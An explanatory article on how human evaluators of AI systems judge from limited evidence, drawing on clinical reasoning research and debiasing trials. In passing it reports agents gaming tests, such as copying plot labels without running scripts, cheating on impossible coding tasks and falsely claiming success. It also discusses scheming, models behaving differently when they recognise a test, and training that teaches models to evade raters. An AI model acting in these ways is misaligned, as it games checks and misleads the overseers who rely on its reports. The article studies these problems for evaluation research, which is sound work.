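# Training people to evaluate AI systems: which methods improve judgement from limited evidence

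## What AI evaluators judge, and how good judgement is measured

An AI evaluator is a person who judges what an AI system can do, or whether it is safe, from tests, transcripts or outputs. Developers rely on evaluators during training, when their ratings of a model's answers shape what it learns, and before release, when they decide whether the test results justify letting others use it. Evaluators usually work from limited evidence and often never find out whether they were right. Psychologists and medical teachers have long tried to improve judgement under similar conditions through lessons on bias, practice with feedback, courses in probability, or more teaching of the subject itself. Much less research deals with people who judge AI.

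The gap matters because AI systems can learn human mistakes. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, calls this problem systematic human error. Human judges may have odd prior beliefs, limited attention, flaws of reasoning or moral blind spots, and models learn from their preferences. When many people rate the same answer, their random errors roughly cancel out, but an error that most of them share remains, and the model is rewarded for exploiting it. The agenda also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its judges do. For example, a judge may be unable to tell from reading the model's code whether it will run. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision,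 and calls the psychology of these judgements "strikingly under-examined".

### Four evaluators at work

A rater scores single outputs, often as paid piecework. A Guardian report, reproduced by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models for the contractor GlobalLogic. She began with 30 minutes per task, but after six months she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Raters can also lack the knowledge a task requires. Earlier guidelines had let GlobalLogic's staff skip prompts outside their expertise, but late in 2024 Google reportedly told them to stop doing so, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

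Workers at other firms describe the same pressure. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor says her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she went over. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom described less time per task and falling pay. These workers' accounts establish that such conditions exist but not how common they are, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

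A transcript reader has more text and, usually, more expertise. Transcripts record the work of agents, AI systems that act over many steps by running commands and using tools. They contain the agent's instructions, its comments, each tool call and what the tool returned. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had five people grade transcripts for faults in the tests themselves, from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a clear fault that affects whether the agent passes). In one case, the agent had to run three scripts and report the labels on two lines in the final plot. It copied the labels from the plotting script without running any of the scripts, and the human grade was 3. In a hacking task, the agent used a secret key that it had apparently memorised in training. This might count as a leak or as fair use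 of public knowledge, and the grader, who was unsure, gave it a 1.

Cases like the second have no firm answer key. The five graders discussed ambiguous transcripts and still reasonably disagreed, and Mohl and colleagues accept that the grades may hide faults that nobody noticed. The length of the transcripts makes the problem worse. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) treats reading every transcript in a large set as impractical and suggests reading a sample, some in full and others only at the start and end.

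Another kind of evaluator, the tester, runs the system and reports a capability. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts at a hacking exercise and the tester writes "30%". Ten attempts is realistic, since in the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, agents built on nine models produced 6,390 transcripts across 71 such exercises, or ten per model and exercise. A result from ten runs is consistent with a wide range of true success rates, and it doesn't show why the other seven attempts failed. One agent in that study refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A tester who mistakes refusal for inability will understate what the system can do. The same can happen because of software bugs or weak elicitation, which means too little effort spent on the prompts and tools that bring out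 a model's best performance.

Whoever writes an overall safety assessment makes the broadest judgement, estimating from all the evidence how likely a system is to be safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines the assessment more narrowly, as an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment may be a structured safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. Evaluators can't safely put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, and may discover a mistake only after release. Ten papers that each suggest the agent is safe make a strong case if their possible errors are independent, but they can all be wrong if they assume the same mistaken theory of how agents behave.

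### Heuristics and biases

All four people use heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that give a quick answer from part of the information. Reading only the start and end of each transcript is a sensible heuristic when there are thousands, but it misleads if the problems tend to be in the middle. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability.

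Four biases recur in the research on training. Anchoring is giving too much weight to a number one has already seen. For example, a tester reads the developer's claim of an 80% success rate, runs a few attempts, and settles on an estimate too close to 80%. Availability bias is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, as when a transcript reader who has just dealt with one spectacular case of cheating overestimates how often agents cheat. Confirmation bias is favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. Someone writing a safety assessment who already thinks the model is safe may look for flaws in the two worrying experiments but not in the eight reassuring ones. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with too little checking, as when a rater approves the grade an AI assistant proposes without opening the source it cites.

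The examples are illustrations, and how often each bias occurs in this work is largely unknown. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that anchoring and other biases known from decision research distort the human feedback behind commercial AI systems, though they acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied those findings to open-ended judgements of text. The argument is plausible, but it extends findings from simpler tasks. Bias is also defined relative to a standard, so without an answer key an observer cannot always tell whether a lenient grader is biased or right.

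### Training a person, changing a procedure, supplying a tool

An organisation can get better verdicts without improving anybody's judgement. It can change the procedure, for example by hiding the developer's claimed score until the tester has written down an estimate, or by having two people read each transcript. It can also supply a tool, such as the AI scanners that Mohl and colleagues built to flag suspicious transcripts, which found some faults that the human reviewers would have struggled to find, or could not have found, unaided. Training is instruction or practice that changes what the person can do. An organisation can tell the difference by testing people again without the help. Trained readers should still do better, whereas readers who improved because of a scanner will probably lose the improvement.

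Most proposals for improving AI evaluators' judgement involve procedures and tools. The AI Security Institute proposes research on giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's answers, letting raters talk before they decide, and having two copies of a strong model argue in front of a human judge. Its list on systematic error comes closest to training with the question of whether people can learn how much time to spend on each choice. Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation, but expect such measures to be insufficient because they see human judgement as fundamentally limited. They reach that view by argument and have in mind systems far beyond human ability, so experiments are still needed to show how much training could help people who judge present-day systems.

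### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Any such experiment needs a measure of good judgement, and the common measures can give different results. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It ignores how sure the person was, so researchers often ask for probabilities as well. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 75% of the answers that an evaluator gives a 75% chance of being correct should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones.

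The Brier score combines the two. For N judgements, with p the stated probability and o the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if it was not),

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

so that 0 is perfect and lower is better.

If a system answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and an evaluator says "75% likely correct" every time, her calibration is perfect. Her squared error is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 for each correct answer and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 for each wrong one, so her Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. But she has not identified any of the errors. She knows only the base rate, meaning how common correct answers are before anyone looks at a particular answer.

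Two invented colleagues show what the score leaves out. Both sort the same 100 answers into a pile of 80, of which 72 are correct, and a pile of 20, of which 3 are correct. Ben's probabilities match those proportions. Carla's are too extreme for the large pile and too generous to the small one. Counting any probability below 50% as a verdict of "wrong":

| Evaluator | Stated probabilities | Calibration | Brier score | Errors caught, of 25 |
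|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% for all 100 | perfect | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% for 80, 15% for 20 | perfect | 0.0975 | 17 |
| Carla | 99% for 80, 40% for 20 | poor | 0.1165 | 17 |

Carla is badly calibrated and far more useful than Ann.

Training can therefore improve people's calibration without helping them detect errors. Suppose Ann used to give every answer a 90% chance of being correct, for a Brier score of 0.21. After a short lesson on the system's overall success rate, she lowers this to 75%. Her calibration becomes perfect and her Brier score improves to 0.1875, but she still catches no errors. So a training study must report error detection (the share of wrong answers that people marked as wrong) as well as calibration. It must also report false alarms, since someone who rejects every answer catches every error.

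Real data show the same divergence. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions and scored the majority answers of groups of three. Unaided groups were right 62.5% of the time. With an AI tool that split each question into subtasks and suggested answers to the ones it was confident about, groups reached 64.5%. This overall figure does not show that group accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that the model itself got wrong. The comparison is observational, so the tool may not have caused the fall.

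Shi and colleagues also rescaled the confidence that AI models stated in their own answers. This improved calibration over the pooled questions, but they warn that it need not make errors easier to pick out. If rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The AUROC, a common measure of this separation, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was 0.73 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 0.68 for Gemini, and 0.64 when agreement among the human raters was used as the signal.

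### What a convincing training study needs

Even with good measures, a weak study design can give misleading results. If evaluators choose whether to take a course, the keen ones will enrol, and they may already have been better judges. Random assignment addresses this problem. A comparison group matters because people tend to improve at a test simply by taking it twice. Ideally, that group spends the same number of hours on other instruction, so that researchers don't mistake the effects of attention and effort for the effect of the course.

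Test items need known answers, which may be the hardest condition to meet in AI evaluation. Korn and Welty (2026) note in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the "ground truth" in machine learning usually relies on human ratings. A trainee who scores well against such ratings may only have learned to agree with earlier raters, including where they were wrong. Faults can also be rare. Mohl and colleagues estimate that if one transcript in ten has a fault, someone must screen about 1,000 to find 100 confirmed cases. They planted faults in tasks to help develop their scanners. A trainer could do the same to get transcripts with known answers, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. For broader judgements, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can check but a novice cannot, or finished research projects whose results are known.

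Retention is how long the effect of training lasts, and a test at the end of a course cannot measure it. Evaluators may apply a lesson months later, so a study of training needs a delayed test, preferably one that trainees do not expect.

Transfer is whether training helps on tasks unlike those practised. AI evaluators need it more than most people do because the systems and the tests keep changing. To measure it, researchers should give people who have learned to spot leaked answers in coding transcripts a hacking exercise or a customer-service conversation, without reminding them of the lesson. If they improve only on more coding transcripts, they may have learned the quirks of one benchmark.

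## How an evaluator's situation differs from a clinician's

Like doctors, AI evaluators reach a verdict from a limited number of tests on something whose inner workings they can only partly observe. Researchers have studied doctors' judgement more closely than that of almost any other profession, but a method that improves diagnosis may depend on things that evaluators lack, such as long experience of the same diseases.

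### What makes an experienced doctor good

*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* attributes the skill of expert diagnosticians more to a large, well-organised store of knowledge about diseases than to superior problem-solving, which studies have consistently found is not what sets them apart. This knowledge is made up of "illness scripts", a clinician's mental summaries of how diseases usually arise and show themselves. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* lists the three parts of a script: the enabling conditions that make the disease more or less likely, the fault in the body, and the consequences that a doctor can observe. A script for shingles might contain an older patient who once had chickenpox, a virus that has become active again in a nerve, and a rash. Few other rashes look like this one, which *The challenge of cognitive science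 for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) describes as extremely painful clusters of blisters on reddened skin that stop at the midline of the body.

Doctors build these scripts slowly. *Expertise in clinical pathology* summarises a model by Boshuizen and Schmidt in which students first learn networks of biological facts and reason from mechanism to symptom in many small steps. After using the same chains of reasoning repeatedly in the clinic, they skip the middle steps and go straight from symptom to diagnosis. Finally, scripts replace the networks. Consistent with this model, *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that students remember more details of a case than experts do, apparently because students have to work out each symptom separately. A memory test would therefore wrongly rank students above experts.

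Scripts come mainly from direct experience, so they depend on where a doctor has worked. A doctor who trained in a region without malaria may have no usable script for it. *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy* notes that medical students also begin to form scripts from reasoning tasks during their studies. An organisation that trains evaluators could assemble such exercises far sooner than its staff could accumulate decades of practice.

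Doctors with scripts in memory start a diagnosis fast. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* describes how experience suggests one or more possibilities almost instantly, after which slower analysis applies formal rules to reach the final diagnosis. Doctors can cut this slower analysis short, and Croskerry and colleagues name premature closure, settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out the alternatives, as a common cause of error. The analysis can also take months. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and found that much of their reasoning ran across several visits, as they reinterpreted old findings in light of new ones.

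Experts often can't explain their fast judgements. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and drew out a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for newcomers. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely, but not whether its graduates caught more infections. Still, asking experts about particular cases would suit AI evaluation, where a few experienced transcript readers may notice things they have never written down.

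A doctor who diagnoses one sort of problem well may do poorly on another, which medical educators call case specificity. *Illness scripts in nursing* likewise describes clinical reasoning as dependent on context and specific to a domain. Error rates also vary between branches of medicine. Croskerry and colleagues put them at probably under 5% in specialties that rely on images or visible signs, such as radiology and dermatology; 10–15% in emergency, internal and family medicine; and around 45% in psychiatry. These figures come from studies that established the correct diagnosis in different ways, so they indicate only roughly how difficult the work is and don't show which doctors are more skilled.

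### When experience produces sound intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, and Klein on practitioners whose intuition worked, such as fire crew commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

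A burning building usually gives early signs that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn to notice them. A trader can't learn to predict a share price from public information in the same way, because the price already reflects any information that would help. A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain, which is why even good poker players lose many hands. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

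Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has met these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident about each candidate. He and Klein also warn that people become overconfident when pieces of evidence agree, even if the evidence is weak and repetitive. An evaluator who reads ten similar, reassuring experiments may become overconfident in this way.

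*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributes psychologists' differing opinions of experts to the kinds of task they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied clinical psychologists and others who judge human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had studied physicists and others who work with static things. Shanteau found skill among livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Skill tended to develop where the problem was predictable, the task was repetitive, good feedback was available and experts agreed about what they were looking at.

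Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both of his lists. Kahneman and Klein call this mixed record "fractionated expertise" and regard it as normal. An auditor may be good at checking hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. AI evaluators could easily show the same split between checking whether an agent completed its task and judging whether the agent is deceptive.

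Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, named two kinds of learning environment. Feedback is accurate and timely in a "kind" environment, and missing or misleading in a "wicked" one, where people can grow confident in judgements that are wrong. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his predictions came true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015) widens the definition, calling an environment kind when the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they later apply it, and wicked when the two differ.

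### Clinician and evaluator compared

| | Clinician | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Thousands of patients, many with the same common diseases | Thousands of outputs for a rater; very few complete safety assessments for anyone |
| Stability | Most diseases change slowly | Developers replace models within months |
| Base rates | Often published by age group or region | Seldom known, and different for each model and test |
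| Outcome feedback | Partial and sometimes late | Immediate for some tasks, almost absent for others |
| Categories | An international classification of diseases | Few agreed categories; careful graders disagree |
| Type of error | Familiar disease patterns, with exceptions | Failures unlike those of a person with similar abilities |
| Effect of approval | A disease does not depend on the doctor's opinion | Developers train models to produce outputs that people approve of |
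| Behaviour under test | Usually the same, though some patients pretend | May differ if the system recognises a test |

Evaluators differ greatly in how many cases they see, which the first row does not show. At 15 minutes per response, the pace that the GlobalLogic rater described, someone working full time would judge more than 6,000 responses a year. Such a rater has plenty of cases but no way of learning which of her ratings were wrong. People who write overall safety assessments also lack this feedback, and they see few cases because there are only so many major models to assess. Testers fall in between, but their totals can make them overestimate their experience, because ten attempts by one model at one exercise are less varied than ten patients.

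Any scripts evaluators form may soon go out of date because models are replaced so often. Anthropic published safety reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, within the first four months of 2026, so a reader who had learned the first model's habits would soon have been reading transcripts from the second. But some patterns probably recur across models. The agent that copied labels from a plotting script instead of running it was exploiting a weakness in the test, and a different model could exploit it too. Scripts about faulty tests may therefore stay useful for longer than scripts about a particular model's quirks. Researchers could check this by training readers on one model's transcripts and testing them on its successor's.

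Base rates matter in medicine because many diseases share the same symptoms. Croskerry and colleagues count about 19,000 diseases in the international classification and probably fewer than 200 symptoms. A headache alone has some 300 possible explanations, and doctors can narrow them down only because they know which are common. That knowledge helps in most cases but can mislead them when the cause is rare. Stroke, for example, affects about two children in 100,000, so it may not occur to a doctor whose young patient shows signs of it.

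Evaluators have some base rates, but only for narrow circumstances. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. A transcript reader who used 45% as her starting estimate for ordinary coding tasks would accuse far too many agents of cheating, because ordinary tasks give an agent less reason to cheat. Evaluators have no comparable starting estimate for scheming, because nobody has a large set of earlier systems for which it is known whether they were scheming.

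The contrast over categories looks weaker in psychiatry. Psychiatrists have no reliable biological test for the disorders they diagnose, so they compare a patient's behaviour with descriptions that experts have agreed on. The criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder allow 636,120 combinations of symptoms, so patients with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms. Croskerry and colleagues connect psychiatry's high error rate with the lack of objective measurements. Someone who judges an AI system's motives from its behaviour is in a similar position.

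An evaluator has an advantage over a psychiatrist because she can run the same system again from the same starting point, change one sentence of its instructions and see what happens. If she has access to the model's internal workings, she can also look for evidence there.

### Who learns about mistakes

Medicine gives doctors less dependable feedback than its reputation suggests, so their judgement may not be fully reliable even after years of experience. Doctors can see whether a treatment worked when a patient comes back, but a patient who stays away may have recovered, changed doctors or died. Even in hospital, doctors can miss a disease without finding out. Croskerry and colleagues describe a review of 31 studies that compared diagnoses in intensive care with autopsy results. About 28% of the patients had a disease that their doctors had missed, and in 8% the missed diagnosis may have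 caused or contributed to the death. Many of those errors would have gone undetected without an autopsy.

Some AI evaluation tasks offer better feedback than that. If a rater says that a piece of code works, running it can show within seconds whether she is right. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "crisp", meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Working arrangements often keep raters from getting this feedback. A rater who must move on after 15 minutes may have no time to run the code, and one whose employer never returns corrected ratings learns nothing from her mistakes.

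Misleading feedback may be worse than none. Suppose a model fails an evaluator's honesty test, the developer trains it until it passes, and the evaluator takes the pass as evidence that her test made the model honest. She may be right, but the training may only have taught the model to give the answers the test rewards. In that case she is like the physician with unwashed hands, because the response to her judgement produced the result that seems to confirm it.

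Organisations can deliberately make the learning environment kinder. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* reports that doing so improves judgements of probability. For transcript readers, this could mean practising on transcripts with planted faults and getting the answer straight after each verdict, so long as the practice cases resemble the ones they see at work.

### Strange errors, approval and recognised tests

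People learn over a lifetime how other people make mistakes. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can usually add, and a carefully written report usually comes from a careful author. These expectations don't hold for AI systems. Voudouris and colleagues point out that such systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested could see. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check the file name.

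People can learn to recognise signs that are strange to them at first. The signs of infection in newborns puzzle anyone who knows only adult patients, but the nurses learned them because the signs were regular and the nurses could soon see from the babies' condition who was right. Evaluators could learn to recognise the odd mistakes of AI systems under the same conditions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such mistakes may be easy to correct once someone has noticed them.

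Training a model for approval causes a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose that raters learn to distrust answers without citations. The developer trains the next model on their ratings, and it adds citations to everything, including its false claims. A missing citation used to be a valid cue, but it no longer helps raters because the model was trained on ratings that relied on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of training to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The problem depends on verdicts being used in training, so it should affect a developer's own raters more than an outside tester whose results the developer never trains on. Medicine has no close equivalent, because the shingles rash does not change when doctors learn to recognise it.

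The last row of the table concerns the possibility that a system behaves better during a test than in use. The file name "scheming_test.py" would be an obvious clue that it was being tested. There may be subtler clues that a human reviewer might never check for, because models can infer who wrote a text from slight features of its style. If a system recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, none of the transcripts the evaluator reads come from the situation she has to make a prediction about. That is a wicked environment in the wider, 2015 sense, and reading more transcripts of the same kind would make her more confident but no more accurate. The file-name example shows how a system could learn that it is being tested, but not how often systems notice or what they do about it.

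Some patients behave differently because they are being examined, and doctors don't handle this especially well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in detecting malingering, or faking an illness. A doctor who suspects malingering can at least ask how the patient behaves at home. An evaluator can remove obvious signs of a test, rename the file and run the test again. If the results change, that suggests the system was responding to something she changed. If they don't, the system may be behaving as it always does, or it may have picked up a clue that she missed.

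### Which evaluation tasks resemble clinical work

Reading transcripts for faulty tests is the part of an evaluator's work that comes closest to a clinician's. Like an X-ray, a transcript doesn't change while the reader studies it, and the same faults turn up in different tests. Rechecking the files can often confirm a suspicion. An agent that reports a result without running the program that produces it is almost as recognisable as a shingles rash. Readers could plausibly build mental scripts for such cases if someone tells them when they are wrong. The ambiguous cases, such as the secret key that an agent had apparently memorised, are more like psychiatric diagnoses.

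An evaluator should estimate a success rate by counting and calculating, and clinical intuition helps little with this. Explaining the failures is much more like diagnosis. A failure, like a symptom, can have several possible causes, and the evaluator can test them one at a time by repairing a broken tool or rewriting the prompt and running the exercise again. She often has her answer the same day, sooner than most doctors get feedback.

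Rating tasks fall at different points on the scale. Checking dates or lines of code gives a rater repeated cases with firm answers, which is better than most clinics offer. Deciding which of two essays gives wiser advice may have no answer that experts would agree on. A rater can do both kinds of task in the same hour and feel equally sure of both, so her confidence is a poor guide to which of her verdicts to trust.

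An overall safety assessment is the evaluation task least like clinical work. It is closer to long-range political forecasting, in which Tetlock found experienced experts no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasts have practically no valid cues to work from. Safety assessment may have some, but researchers do not yet know which present-day measurements, if any, predict dangerous behaviour later. An assessor can't discover them from experience when the cases are few and the outcomes are missing. She also can't easily use a formula to make the decision. Formulas outperform people when cues are weak, mainly because they apply the cues consistently, but building one requires a body of similar cases with a measurable result.

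### Whether training judges could be enough

Bowkis and colleagues go further and doubt that training evaluators can solve the problem at all. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe, while people or other agents judge the results. Many of those judgements are "fuzzy", meaning they lack clear criteria and competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy judgements are easy, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The worrying ones are those that people get systematically wrong.

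Bowkis and colleagues write that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lacks safe feedback loops. If evaluators wrongly judge a system safe, the damage could be catastrophic by the time its release reveals the mistake. Many scientific mistakes can be discovered through experiments that do no harm. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea.

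They add that AI-generated research will probably be harder to review than human research. Some of its errors will be unlike those humans make, and the AI's training will have removed many of the errors that reviewers notice. Agents will also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow. They think even carefully selected and trained judges will probably fall short, so they look instead to two technical approaches. One trains agents on easier tasks whose results people can check, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. The other, scalable oversight, includes methods that break a difficult judgement into parts that are easier to check.

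The argument is strong where it concerns the final verdict. There are no confirmed examples of a scheming superhuman system, so no course can teach someone to recognise one from past examples, and the kind of bias course that researchers have tried with doctors would not supply any. The argument is weaker against training in general, because a method can be worth having even if it is insufficient by itself. Even without feedback on the final verdict, evaluators make many smaller judgements that have answers, such as whether an experiment tested what its designers claimed it tested. People could also practise on the finished research projects proposed as material for studying oversight.

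The remedies that Bowkis and colleagues propose still leave people with a good deal to judge. They acknowledge that human experts may disagree about a question even after it is separated from the rest of a safety assessment. One such question might be how much an experiment on a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous trait, reveals about whether the next system is scheming.

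They also describe an early stage of automation in which agents run experiments, generate tests and monitor other models, while people make most of the judgements behind the safety assessment. People decide whether results will hold outside the experiment, and whether a model has improved or has only learned to score well on one measure. They also decide whether the tests cover enough situations and whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. The agents' work also involves choices that someone should review, such as which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. At this stage, a modest improvement in human judgement could change a decision about release.

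Now may also be the easiest time to train people. Bowkis and colleagues observe that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning reveals their intentions or their actions are openly deceptive. Trainers can therefore collect real cases with fairly certain answers. But evaluators who practise on these cases may learn to rely on such obvious signs, and then pass a later model that misbehaves without them.

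## Trials of bias teaching and knowledge teaching in medicine

Doctors sometimes have all the facts they need about a patient and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Some medical teachers blame cognitive biases and teach doctors to notice them, while others blame gaps in knowledge and teach more about the diseases. People who train AI evaluators face a similar choice between teaching about bias and teaching more about how AI systems and their tests go wrong.

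### Two explanations of the same mistake

Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe a patient with obesity and poorly controlled diabetes whose left leg is red, warm and painful. These signs fit the familiar pattern of cellulitis, a skin infection. But the patient has also had recent surgery, has been immobile and takes oral contraceptives, which all point towards a blood clot in a deep vein. A doctor who settles on cellulitis may know that these factors suggest a clot and still not consider one.

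Pat Croskerry, a leading advocate of teaching doctors about bias, would call this premature closure. More lectures on clots may not prevent it if the doctor never asks what else could be wrong. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) call debiasing an essential skill for sound clinical reasoning. According to Hartigan and colleagues, it requires doctors to know the common biases, notice when one is affecting their thinking, decide to intervene and apply a remedy, all without becoming unable to make a decision. The remedy may be a cognitive forcing strategy, which is a deliberate prompt to reconsider at a point where mistakes are common. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on a hand X-ray always looks for a second.

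A habit like this might help with diseases the course never mentioned, which would be valuable to people evaluating AI systems that change every few months. Croskerry's side can also cite studies of past mistakes. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports that investigators found faulty reasoning in around 75% of the errors they examined in malpractice claims and patients' files. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) adds that these faults are hard to detect because doctors reason quickly, rarely write down the steps and may not be aware of them. The article argues that biases contribute to diagnostic errors and mentions in passing that Geoffrey Norman and colleagues disagree. They argued in 2017 that gaps in knowledge are the main cause.

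Norman (2024) argues in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that errors arise in slow, analytical thinking as well as in fast intuition, and that in both cases the doctor lacks access to the right knowledge. On this view, the doctor missed the clot because the link between surgery, contraceptives and clots was too weak in the doctor's memory to bring a clot to mind. A warning about bias would give the doctor a reason to doubt cellulitis but would not suggest a better diagnosis.

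Hartigan and colleagues describe a trial in which Norman encouraged residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, to slow down. The residents spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate, which suggests that haste wasn't causing their errors. Attempts to mislead doctors don't always work. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, researchers varied how a colleague described a patient during the handover in a simulated emergency. The description made no difference to how long doctors took to reach the correct diagnosis, and only a third of them resolved the emergency correctly.

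The two sides differ partly over terminology. If a doctor knows about clots but fails to think of one, Croskerry can call the failure a bias and Norman can call it a lack of access to knowledge. Trials can show which kind of teaching leads to fewer errors, but they can't settle which name is better.

### Biases that appear in hindsight

Studies of past mistakes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the investigators already know the diagnosis was wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much this matters by asking 37 physicians to read eight written accounts of a doctor working through a case and pick out, from a list, the biases each one showed. The outcome implied that the doctor had been right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct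 and 3.45 when it seemed incorrect.

The physicians also disagreed about which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they had probably thought about diagnostic error more than most doctors have. However, the cases were ambiguous, and physicians might agree more about an obvious mistake.

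Teachers can hardly train people to name the bias in a case if experts can't agree on which bias it is. But doctors may not need to name it, because asking "what else could this be?" may help them avoid an error whether its cause is anchoring or premature closure.

The hindsight effect would probably also distort reviews of AI evaluations. If a model causes harm after release, reviewers may find bias in a safety assessment they would otherwise have called careful. They could guard against this by reading old assessments without knowing which turned out to be right.

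### What doctors did after lessons on bias

Many studies of bias courses do not test whether participants make fewer errors. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, Ginsburg (2025) describes giving a 30-minute lecture to 14 first-year residents. One resident claimed good or extensive knowledge of debiasing strategies before the lecture, and 11 did afterwards. All 14 said they were likely to change how they worked, but Ginsburg did not test their diagnoses. A much longer course run by Reilly improved residents' ability to recognise biases, but Hartigan and colleagues note the same omission there.

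People can become more aware of a bias and still make the error. In workshops described in *Raising awareness of cognitive biases during diagnostic reasoning* (van Geene, de Groot and colleagues, 2016), medical students read cases based on real emergency telephone calls. Some versions included a striking but irrelevant detail. The students discussed how the detail had misled them, and some were shaken to learn that the real patient had died after the doctors made the same mistake. They approached the second case more cautiously and with less confidence, but irrelevant details misled them again. The workshops were small and had no untrained comparison group, so they can't show how often awareness fails to prevent the error.

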